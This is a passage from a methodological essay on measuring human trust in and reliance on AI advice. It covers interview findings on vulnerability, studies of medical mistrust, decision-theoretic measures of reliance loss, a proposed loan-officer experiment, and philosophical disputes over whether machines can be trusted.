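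They also expected more than accuracy. A practitioner who worked on business software said that a system should not make recommendations in its owner's interest. Some decision subjects wanted a say in the outcome, which better predictions would not have given them. One felt like a statistic, another felt "filtered out", and the loan applicant wanted to negotiate. Two decision subjects, however, defined the goal as "the best answer in the shortest time", which a fast and accurate system would provide.

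Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that vulnerability involves more than losing money and positive expectations involve more than high accuracy, although experiments often present them that way. The two conditions are closely connected, because each loss the interviewees described corresponds to an expectation that could fail.

| What the person counts on | What she loses if it fails |
|---|---|
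| A correct diagnosis | Her health |
| Advice she can defend to others | Her reputation, and perhaps her job |
| A recommendation that serves her and not the system's owner | A better option |
| A chance to explain her circumstances | Her say in the decision |
| No verdict on her looks | Some of her self-respect |

The dating app fits least well because an unflattering verdict on someone's looks may hurt more if it is right, whereas the harm to a loan applicant comes from the prediction being wrong. The verdict involves a failure of trust only if the person was counting on the app not to judge her looks.

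Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) write in *Trust in Clinical AI* that clinicians who rely on a bad system risk harming patients and damaging their own careers. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) cites research by He and colleagues in which workers' preferences about automation depended partly on the threat of AI displacing people. A worker who fears being replaced may keep a task from a system because the system does it well.

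### The trust of decision subjects

A decision subject receives no advice, so experimenters can't infer his trust from whether he follows it. He can show distrust in other ways, for instance by changing doctors, applying elsewhere or contesting the decision.

A decision subject's trust may depend more on people than on the system. One job applicant told Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues that employers should at least tell applicants when they use AI. Another distrusted any mixture of human and machine because nobody had defined which had priority. Five of the seven decision subjects said a safety certificate's value would depend on who issued it. Practitioners considered it quite important to explain how their teams worked, but no decision subject connected this with trust.

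A questionnaire that asks an applicant only about "the system" leaves out the officer and the bank. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* avoids this by collecting separate ratings of the human adviser, the AI system and the two together. The researchers inferred from the pattern of ratings that participants still held the human responsible for the advice. But they did not ask about responsibility directly, so participants may simply have thought less of an adviser who made mistakes.

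### Who has more to lose?

Two people who face the same decision can also face different risks. Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, studied this among Black and white Americans. Their 187 participants first completed a 12-item scale of medical mistrust, with items such as whether doctors have the best interests of the respondent's ethnic group in mind. A week later, they imagined sending photographs of their skin to be checked for cancer. Half read that a doctor would make the decision, and half that an AI system would. All of them rated their trust in the process and the result from 1 to 7.

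| | Trust in the doctor | Trust in the AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low medical mistrust | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| High medical mistrust | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

The difference was statistically significant only among people with low mistrust. Lee and Rich conclude that the familiar preference for human decisions may not extend to people who have reason to mistrust the humans making them. This is plausible, but they tested each group separately, which doesn't show that the groups differ. The gap was 0.45 points smaller in the high-mistrust group, and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. The evidence is clearer that people with high mistrust trusted the doctor less. In this scenario the AI system replaced the doctor, so the ratings don't show how patients feel about a doctor who takes AI advice.

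Lee and Rich then interviewed 21 people, most of whom had medium or high mistrust. Six of them, all Black, raised the possibility of biased AI before the interviewers did, and wanted to know how accurate the system was on darker skin. Six others, three of whom were also Black, thought AI could not be biased, so an experimenter can't use a participant's ethnicity to infer what they fear. One woman worried that someone might leak or hack photographs of a private part of her body, which could happen even if the diagnosis was correct.

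The mistrust scale's items are mainly about how doctors treat the respondent's ethnic group. They concern how likely bad treatment is, not how much harm it would do, so the scale does not quite measure vulnerability. In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) address that harm. They argue that people with money and security can bear the consequences if their trust is misplaced, whereas people without them may reasonably find the risk too great or demand stronger evidence first.

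Suppose two applicants both believe that a lender's system is right 80% of the time, and either can walk away without losing anything. The first would lose as much from a wrong decision as he would gain from a right one, so he should apply. The second would lose nine times as much as he would gain, so he should not. A researcher who saw only their choices might wrongly conclude that the second applicant was badly informed.

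Knowles and colleagues also expect a person's general readiness to trust to change when her circumstances do. They reject the view, which they attribute to Mayer and colleagues and to Lee and See, that this readiness is a stable part of her personality. They argue for this without new data, but researchers could test it by following people whose income or legal status changes.

Having more to lose is not always a reason to distrust AI, because the alternative may be worse. Three of Lee and Rich's interviewees thought an AI system might avoid the prejudices of human doctors. An applicant who expects a loan officer to discriminate against him could prefer a flawed AI system for the same reason.

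Paying participants equally doesn't give them equal stakes in an experiment. A 50-cent penalty may mean nothing to a student who does online tasks for fun but matter to someone who relies on that income to pay rent.

### Advice without a correct answer

Advice on whether to put a friend or a career first can't be scored for accuracy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight such dilemmas. In one, a person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and the researchers matched their replies to each participant's values. The table shows what a participant who valued caring for others above achievement would have seen, and how often participants chose each type of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

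| What matched the participant's values | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | A friendship lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

Accuracy can't explain these choices, since all the advisers were equally accurate. The researchers suggest that people may value a different view if it starts from what they care about. But they inferred each participant's preferred option from the questionnaire without checking what she would have done. A participant who cares deeply about her friends might still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the adviser that was supposed to disagree with her actually agreed.

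Participants also considered using the same advisers for six new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to an apology. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult them, and 38% of the time when an adviser would act on their behalf. Because the tasks were the same, the increase reflects the adviser's role. This fits what the decision subjects said about losing control. However, the choices were hypothetical and the researchers did not measure trust. Participants may have wanted to keep control because they feared mistakes, would have to answer for the result, or thought a person ought to do such things.

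An experimenter can study expectations even when there is no correct answer. She can ask participants beforehand what they want from the advice, and afterwards whether they got it.

### Is task complexity a condition of trust?

Five of the people whom Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed said that trust in AI also requires a complex task. Two of them explained that a task is complex when a person can't judge the quality of the recommendation. The researchers therefore propose complexity as a third condition for trust, alongside vulnerability and positive expectations. They reason that someone who already knows the answer has no conflict to resolve between her own opinion and the system's.

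This reasoning is sound, but it supports a condition about whether the person can check the answer, rather than how complex the task is. The colour of a team's uniform in a film is a simple question, but a participant who can't remember the film has no way to check the answer. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a few minutes. Trust therefore matters for the film question and hardly at all for the sudoku. Jacovi and colleagues had already required that the person depend on the advice, and Lee and See's definition mentions uncertainty, so the proposed condition is less new than it seems.

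Sometimes nobody can check the advice in time. One practitioner considered long-term decisions complex, and *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of predicting how Alzheimer's disease will progress. Such predictions are about months or years in the future, so clinicians get no immediate feedback to help them adjust their trust.

Researchers often define a task's complexity without reference to the person doing it. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it by the number of pieces of information in the task, the number of steps, and any changes in either along the way. By this definition, a trip with 12 features to compare is equally complex for a tourist and a travel agent. Of the 127 papers it surveys, only three considered complexity in the task design, and about two thirds did not report how risky the task was.

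*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) then varied complexity in an experiment. In it, 258 crowdworkers chose routes for a trip with the help of an AI system that was right two thirds of the time. They had to consider four, eight or 12 features. Some planned an immediate trip with precise information, and others planned a trip two weeks away with incomplete information.

Participants generally relied on the system more, but less appropriately, when the task was complex and uncertain. In the most complex version of the future trip, however, they became better at using the advice again. Their reported trust did not change with complexity or uncertainty, although the researchers had predicted both would raise it.

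The interviewees could still be right despite these results. Even if trust can exist only when people can't check the advice, their ratings need not rise when checking gets harder, because someone planning an easy trip may give an equally high rating out of confidence. A better test would be whether ratings predict reliance more strongly when people can't check. Chancey and colleagues found such a strengthening when people had something to lose. Experimenters should also ask participants how hard they find the task, because in an earlier study by Parkes, reliance on a decision aid increased with how hard people found the task, not with its objective complexity.

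### How much can interviews prove?

Fourteen people are too few to show how common any of these concerns is. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues recruited partly among colleagues and friends, and four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering. But the researchers claim only that such concerns exist, and a few people are enough to show that. In a larger study, *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held 15 focus groups with patients, who also raised concerns beyond money, including safety.

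A more serious difficulty is that experimenters may agree that some risks aren't financial. A researcher who deducts 10 cents for a wrong answer may use money because she can control it, and assume that people respond to other losses in much the same way. Interviews can't test this assumption, because people may call responsibility a risk but treat it exactly as they would a small fine, or never mention it and still be strongly affected by it.

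Some experiments show that people respond to other losses. Participants in Hoesterey and Onnasch's virtual-reality experiment checked an automated aid more carefully when a mistake could mean a fall from 70 metres. But the experiment did not compare the fall with a payment on the same task, so we can't tell whether money would have had the same effect. The interviews are best read as a source of losses to test in such comparisons.

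A definition of vulnerability can also be so broad that it excludes nothing. At one point Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues describe vulnerability as feeling that one might be "emotionally attacked". Taken literally, this would leave out someone who calmly risks her savings and include someone who finds a chatbot rude. If every discomfort counted, nearly all participants would be vulnerable in nearly all experiments, and Vereschak and colleagues could not have criticised any of the experiments in their 2021 survey for lacking stakes.

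A narrower rule would still cover most of what the interviewees described. A loss would count towards vulnerability if the person would mind it and it would happen because the AI failed to do what she was counting on it to do. Blame for a bad loan that the system recommended would count, and so would a biased refusal, but boredom with the task would not. Some cases, such as the dating app, would remain hard to classify, but researchers would have to say which expectation is at risk before claiming that someone is vulnerable.

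### A loan experiment with more at stake

An experimenter could extend the usual loan experiment to test whether these other losses affect trust or reliance beyond the effect of money. Participants would play the loan officer and judge 20 applications with advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. Each would gain 10p for every correct decision and lose 10p for every wrong one. Since everyone would have the same money at stake, any further change in trust or reliance would have to come from the added losses.

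The first addition is a consequence for another person. The applicants would be real participants who, in an earlier session, filled in an application and decided what to do with a £2 loan that the experimenter doubles to £4. They could repay £3 and keep £1, or keep everything. That choice determines whether approving the loan is correct. For half the officers, decisions would affect what the applicants receive, so wrongly refusing an honest applicant would cost that person £1. The other half would judge the same applications, but their decisions would affect only their own pay.

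Half the officers in each of these groups would also be accountable, knowing from the start that they must explain two randomly chosen decisions to a reviewer in a ten-minute call. The rule has to cover decisions that follow the advice as well as those that reject it. Otherwise officers could avoid explaining themselves by agreeing with the system.

Before seeing any advice, all officers would rate how much they would mind different results of following a wrong recommendation, such as losing 10p, costing an applicant £1 or struggling to justify the decision. They would separately estimate how likely the advice is to be wrong. The experimenter could also survey them a week earlier, as Lee and Rich did, and ask whether a lender had ever refused them or treated them unfairly. The experimenter could then check whether the same rules make some people feel more exposed than others.

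To measure expected goals, she would ask officers to divide 100 points among goals such as protecting the bank's money, treating groups of applicants equally and finishing quickly. They would then rate from 0 to 100 how far they expect the advice to help with each goal. If w is the share of points that a goal receives and e is the rating for that goal, the overall expectation is

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

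Suppose two officers both rate the system 90 for protecting the bank and 40 for equal treatment. One puts 80% of her points on protecting the bank and 20% on equal treatment, which gives a score of 80. The other reverses those weights, which gives a score of 50. They agree about what the system can do, but the second has much less reason to trust it. The formula lets a high rating on one goal make up for a low rating on another, so the experimenter should also ask whether people would refuse to compromise on any goal.

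The experiment would need about 350 officers to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fairly small average effect of either addition (0.3 standard deviations). It would need about 1,400 to detect whether accountability matters more when another person is affected, if that difference were also 0.3 standard deviations. The table assumes 350 officers.

| Addition | Cost | Ethical limit | Loss of comparability |
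|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for an applicant | 3,500 applicants if every decision counts, or 175 if each decision has a 1-in-20 chance of counting | Applicants must consent to the arrangement and keep their base pay | Reliance also reflects how much officers care about strangers |
| Accountability | About 29 hours of calls | The review must not humiliate officers or affect their pay | Officers may work harder, and they are no longer anonymous |
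| Perceived vulnerability | A few minutes per officer and a study to validate the questions | Questions about debt and discrimination are sensitive and must be optional | No earlier study provides scores on the same questions |
| Expected goals | A few minutes per officer | Mentioning unfairness may create a worry that officers did not have | Scores depend on personal goals, so they can't replace an accuracy figure |

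The last ethical limit is also a practical problem. One of Lee and Rich's interviewees became more worried about an AI system after reading a statement that it was fair, because she had not thought about fairness before. Asking a random half of the officers about their goals only after the task would show whether asking beforehand has a similar effect.

The same experiment could measure the trust of decision subjects. Before anyone judges their applications, applicants would choose between an officer who sees the AI's advice and one who doesn't. The experimenter would then carry out a few of these choices, picked at random. Only the choices of applicants who plan to repay would be informative about trust, because an applicant who plans to keep the money has a reason to prefer whichever officer he thinks he can fool.

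The officers who have only the 10p at stake allow a comparison with earlier experiments. If the other groups report feeling more vulnerable, and their trust ratings predict reliance better, small payments are a poor substitute for the losses people face at work. If all four groups give similar ratings and use the advice similarly, experimenters who study tasks like this one could reasonably keep using small payments alone, which is cheaper.

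## Should experiments measure reliance and stop measuring trust?

Measuring trust properly takes stakes, questionnaires and perhaps a ten-minute call with a reviewer. An experimenter who doubts this is worth the effort could ignore people's attitudes and record only whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice.

### The case for reliance alone

Researchers can observe whether a loan officer followed a recommendation, but they have to infer her trust. Her decision also determines whether the applicant gets the money, whatever she thinks of the system. When the decision has a correct answer, researchers can score how well she used the advice, but they can't mark a trust rating of 5 out of 7 right or wrong without comparing it with something else.

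Raees and Papangelis argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that experiments should measure reliance instead of trust. They point out that someone may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with her, without having assessed its advice. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 also doesn't show which of the next 20 recommendations she would reject.

Raees and Papangelis object to measuring only trust or agreement, but they don't reject all questions about attitudes. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, 20 recorded participants' opinions as well as their behaviour. They also want researchers to find out why people rely on AI inappropriately, and suggest poor self-assessment, bias and the stakes of the task as possible reasons. Researchers could not distinguish between these reasons from a record of clicks alone.

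Like trust ratings, simple counts of reliance don't measure whether people rely on the system at the right times. The officer in the earlier example, who judged 20 applications, switched to the system's answer in nine of 12 disagreements and got 14 applications right. Depending on which nine she chose, she could have got as few as 12 or as many as 18 right, so the same rate of switching can produce an accuracy as low as 60% or as high as 90%.

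### When is following bad advice a mistake?

Suppose the officer knows that the system is right 80% of the time and that she is right 60% of the time. She follows its advice, and the applicant defaults. The usual formula counts this as over-reliance, but if she could not have known that this case was unusual, she made the best choice available.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast and then sees no rain. They argue that researchers should judge a choice by the information and payoffs the person had, and not by how things turned out. To do this, an experiment needs

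- an uncertain fact, such as whether the applicant will repay
- information about that fact, such as the application and the system's advice
- a known relationship between the information and the fact, such as how often the advice is right
- a set of possible actions
- a scoring rule, which gives the payoff for each action and outcome.

Participants must learn enough about all of these for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Otherwise they have to guess what the researchers want, and their guesses will differ. One loan officer might try to avoid every default, while another tries to approve as many good applicants as possible. If the researchers score both on accuracy, they may mistake a difference in goals for an error.

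With a well-specified problem, researchers can ask where a participant went wrong. She may have misjudged at the start how common defaults are, misread the display, given the new information too much or too little weight, or made a poor choice given what she then believed. She may also have misunderstood the instructions, which could look like any of these errors.

Few experiments meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 of the studies in Lai and colleagues' review and found that the standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Only seven paid participants by the same rule that the researchers used to analyse the results. A common problem was telling participants a model's accuracy on earlier data and then showing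 them cases on which its accuracy was different.

Measuring behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee rigour. A randomised experiment without a well-specified problem can still show that advice made people more accurate. But researchers can't conclude that participants relied on the advice too much if they gave them no way to work out how much to rely on it.

### Separating two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to measure how much people lose by following advice too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. The paper compares people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees each case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and chooses between the two answers.

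The officer's 20 applications illustrate this if we add whether the applicants were salaried or self-employed. She and the system disagreed on 12 applications. Eight of these came from salaried applicants, and the system was right about seven of them. The other four came from self-employed applicants, and the officer was right about three of them. She and the system agreed on the remaining eight applications and were right about seven.

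1. **Find the baseline.** This is the better result of always following the system (15 right) or always keeping her own answer (11 right), so it is 15.
2. **Find the benchmark.** The rational decision-maker knows who tends to be right about each kind of applicant. She follows the system on salaried applicants and the officer on self-employed ones, and gets 7 + 7 + 3 = 17 right. Combining the two sources of advice can therefore add at most two correct decisions to the baseline.
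3. **Compare how often each follows the system.** Guo and colleagues count only disagreements. The rational decision-maker follows the system in eight of the 12, or 67%, and the officer in nine, or 75%. The officer therefore over-relies slightly.
4. **Give the rational decision-maker the officer's rate.** She must now follow the system nine times, but can choose the cases. She takes the eight salaried applicants and one self-employed applicant, which costs her half a correct decision on average and leaves 16.5.
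5. **Compare this with what the officer did.** She got 14 right.

Guo and colleagues call the drop from 17 to 16.5 reliance loss and the drop from 16.5 to 14 discrimination loss. They divide each loss by two, the number of decisions that combining the advice could have added.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | (17 − 16.5) ÷ 2 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination loss | (16.5 − 14) ÷ 2 | 1.25 |

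Five sixths of the officer's loss comes from following the system in the wrong cases. She would therefore gain little from being persuaded to follow it slightly less often, and could gain much more from being shown that it does badly with self-employed applicants. The example counts every mistake equally, but the method works with any payoffs, so a bank could count a default as ten times as bad as a lost customer.

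The hardest step in practice is finding the benchmark. Real applications differ in so many ways that each may be unique, in which case nobody can tell from the data who tends to be right about similar cases. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming that the outcome of each case could be known in advance, which would give 19 in the example. They calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases, as the example groups applicants by employment. The upper limit exaggerates people's failings because it includes outcomes that nobody could have predicted. They used it for their main results but confirmed their conclusions with grouped cases.

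They reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. Participants did over-rely, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from misjudging which recommendations to accept, so a warning to trust the system less would not have addressed the main problem.

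In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI, and treated how often they accepted the advice as a measure of trust. The AI was so much better at the task than the participants that they would have done best by nearly always accepting its answer, so the experiment could show little about whether people and AI do better together. In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it immediately. The original comparison of accuracy had not shown this difference.

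The method doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people can choose a value between their own answer and the advice. Researchers also can't use it to tell why someone follows advice in the wrong cases. As Guo and colleagues note, she may misjudge the AI's accuracy or her own. To find out which, researchers studying reliance would have to ask what she expects, and expectations are one of the elements of trust.

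Someone who favors measuring only reliance could accept this and still do without the word "trust". Payoffs would represent what a person can lose, her estimates of accuracy would represent her expectations, and her choices would show how she acted given both. But in Dunning and colleagues' trust games, people's estimates and attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. Researchers don't yet know whether something similar happens when people take advice from AI, and they can find out only if they also measure attitudes.

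### What reliance leaves out

Two bank officers may follow the same 90% of an AI's recommendations for different reasons. One may expect the recommendations to be right, while the other may only want to avoid the paperwork of overruling them. If the bank abolishes the paperwork, probably only the second officer will change her behaviour, and no one could predict that from their past decisions alone.

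People outside the laboratory can often refuse to use a system. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone. Those who use one design are right 80% of the time, but 30% of people refuse to use it, so average accuracy is 74%. Those who use a second design are right 76% of the time, but only 5% refuse, so the average is 75.2%. An experiment that gives everyone the advice would favour the first design, although the second leads to more correct decisions when people can refuse.

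Trust may help predict who will refuse to use AI. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, warn that people may be unwilling to rely on AI they don't trust, even when it diagnoses some cancers better than doctors. *Before and beyond trust* discusses care.data, a scheme to pool patients' medical records in England, and argues that people who doubt an organisation will withdraw when they can. But care.data involved sharing records, not AI advice. Researchers can also observe withdrawal, so someone who favours measuring reliance could add it to the behaviours to record.

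Measuring reliance works once a system is in use. Before then, a hospital has to forecast whether patients will use it. It could give them a trust questionnaire, or let a few hundred try the system and count how many come back. The questionnaire may not forecast better, but a trial can't include people who refuse to take part, and they may be the ones who trust the system least.

Decision subjects are a harder case for the reliance-only view because they have no advice to follow. Some may not know that the system exists. Ryan (2020) points out in *In AI We Trust: Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Reliability* that people who never choose to delegate anything to AI are still vulnerable to it. Researchers can count complaints and appeals, but a loan applicant with no other lender may stay silent even if he distrusts the bank's system.

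### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object to measuring trust in AI because they think there is no such thing. Their argument starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Someone with no choice may also keep buying food from the local shop after a poisoning, relying on it without trusting it. Baier argues that trust depends on the other person's goodwill, and describes it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

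Ryan applies this distinction to AI. He grants that people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but he argues that trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and a trusted party who acts out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. A lift that breaks down or a dog that tears up the sofa can disappoint people but not betray them, and Ryan puts AI in the same category. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the companies that build and use it.

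Some accounts treat trust as a prediction based on past performance and do not require goodwill or obligation. Ryan says this is reliance, not trust. He would presumably say the same of Lee and See's definition, which does not mention the agent's motives.

Ryan's argument gives little support to recording only behaviour, because he uses "reliance" in a different sense. Raees and Papangelis use the word for what people do with advice. Ryan's sense includes confidence, vulnerability and a belief in the system's competence, and a count of accepted recommendations measures none of these. If Ryan is right, experimenters should rename their trust questionnaires but would still need to use them.

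Several philosophers defend a less demanding notion of trust that can apply to machines. Kelp and Simion define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that anything with a function has obligations of a kind. A heart ought to pump blood, and a diagnostic system ought to diagnose correctly. They borrow an example from Katherine Hawley about a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His coworkers can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to expect it of him, so they can't feel betrayed if he doesn't. Kelp and Simion answer the betrayal objection by arguing that people do have a right to expect a diagnostic system to do its job.

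The philosopher J. Adam Carter points out that, on this account, YouTube's recommendation system could be perfectly trustworthy while spreading conspiracy theories, if its function is to keep people watching. Kelp and Simion answer that the system would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. Their answer is reasonable and fits the idea of trust as belief in a particular contract.

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) describes other accounts of trust that extend to machines. Nguyen argues that people trust something when they rely on it without questioning it, so a climber can trust a rope. Ferrario and colleagues describe a simple form of trust in which someone plans to rely on a system without seeking more information about what it can do. Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool if she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to serve its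 purpose, though she would blame its designer if it failed. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) offers a compromise in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Whether an officer trusts a system can depend on which of these definitions we use, even when we agree on everything she does and thinks. Suppose she expects good advice and could lose her job over a bad loan, but still reads every application before accepting a recommendation. She may well trust the system by Lee and See's definition. She doesn't by Nguyen's, because she keeps questioning it, and she can't by Ryan's, because it is a machine. No experiment could settle which definition is right, since all three lead to the same predictions about her. Experimenters can only state which definition they are using and measure what it covers. If they use Nguyen's, they need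 to record how often people check the advice.

Viehoff treats the choice between such accounts as partly a decision about which concept would be most useful. He suggests that either kind would do if everyone shared it and knew what they meant by it. In practice they don't. He also notes a drawback that defenders of the narrow view have overlooked, which is that if machines are not the sort of thing anyone can trust, people lose a way of saying that they distrust them. An applicant who says he distrusts the bank's system seems to be making a sensible complaint, and a questionnaire should let him make it.

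Other parts of the dispute concern facts:

- **Does trust predict adoption?** Researchers could ask people about their trust, their estimates of the system's accuracy and the effort of using it, then see who uses it a month later. If the trust ratings add nothing to the other answers, the case for collecting them becomes much weaker.
- **Do people treat AI as having intentions?** Jacovi and colleagues reserve "reliance" for machines to which people attribute no intent, and think the word unsuitable for AI models for that reason. Whether users attribute intent to a loan program or a chatbot is something researchers can find out, and the answer may differ between the two.
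- **Does the word "trustworthy" protect companies from blame?** Researchers could describe the same faulty system as "trustworthy" to half the participants and "reliable" to the rest, then ask who should compensate the victims. This would test Ryan's prediction, though not his moral view that companies ought to be responsible.

The philosophical question may also change as AI does. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, or systems built for specific tasks. Karen Jones, who also bases trust on goodwill, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a mere tool can have commitments, but allows that notions such as honesty apply to AI systems that people treat as fit to be trusted. It gives a proposal for Anthropic's model Claude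 as an example. The answer may therefore differ between a credit-scoring program and an AI agent that negotiates for its user.

### Matching the measure to the claim

An experimenter who only wants to know whether people use advice well doesn't need to measure trust, because scoring their reliance against a benchmark is a better test. She needs to measure attitudes if she wants to explain people's behaviour or find out what decision subjects think. If she wants to know whether people will adopt a system, she should let them refuse it, and use a trust questionnaire only as a forecast.

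Researchers go wrong when they measure one thing and make a claim about another. If a new logo raises people's estimates of a system's accuracy from 65% to 75%, those estimates become more accurate for a system that is right 80% of the time but less accurate for one that is right half the time. To show that a design improves calibration, a researcher therefore has to test it on both good and bad systems.

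Similarly, a design that frightened the loan officer into rejecting all advice would reduce her over-reliance to zero, but it would also reduce her correct decisions from 14 to 11.

The table lists the minimum evidence for each common claim. Every claim also requires a comparison with a randomly chosen group that did not get the new design.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
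| The design raised trust | Higher scores on questions that fit the stated definition, from people who have something to lose and know it | More agreement with the advice, or higher ratings from people with nothing at stake |
| The design improved calibration | Expectations closer to the system's real performance, for both a better and a worse system | A closer match for one system |
| The design reduced over-reliance | People who knew the payoffs and how good the advice was had followed it more than the benchmark justified, and the design brought them closer to that level without lowering their payoffs | Less agreement overall, or fewer acceptances of wrong advice with no figure for correct advice |
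| The design helped people tell good advice from bad | A wider gap between how often they accept correct and wrong advice, or a lower discrimination loss | Higher final accuracy, which can come from following more of a good system's advice |
| The design won users' acceptance | More people choose the system, and keep using it, when they can easily refuse | Stated intentions, or use of a system that people can't turn off |
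| The design won decision subjects' acceptance | More of the people it affects choose or approve of its use, knowing what it does and having a real alternative | Approval from the staff who use it, or a lack of complaints |
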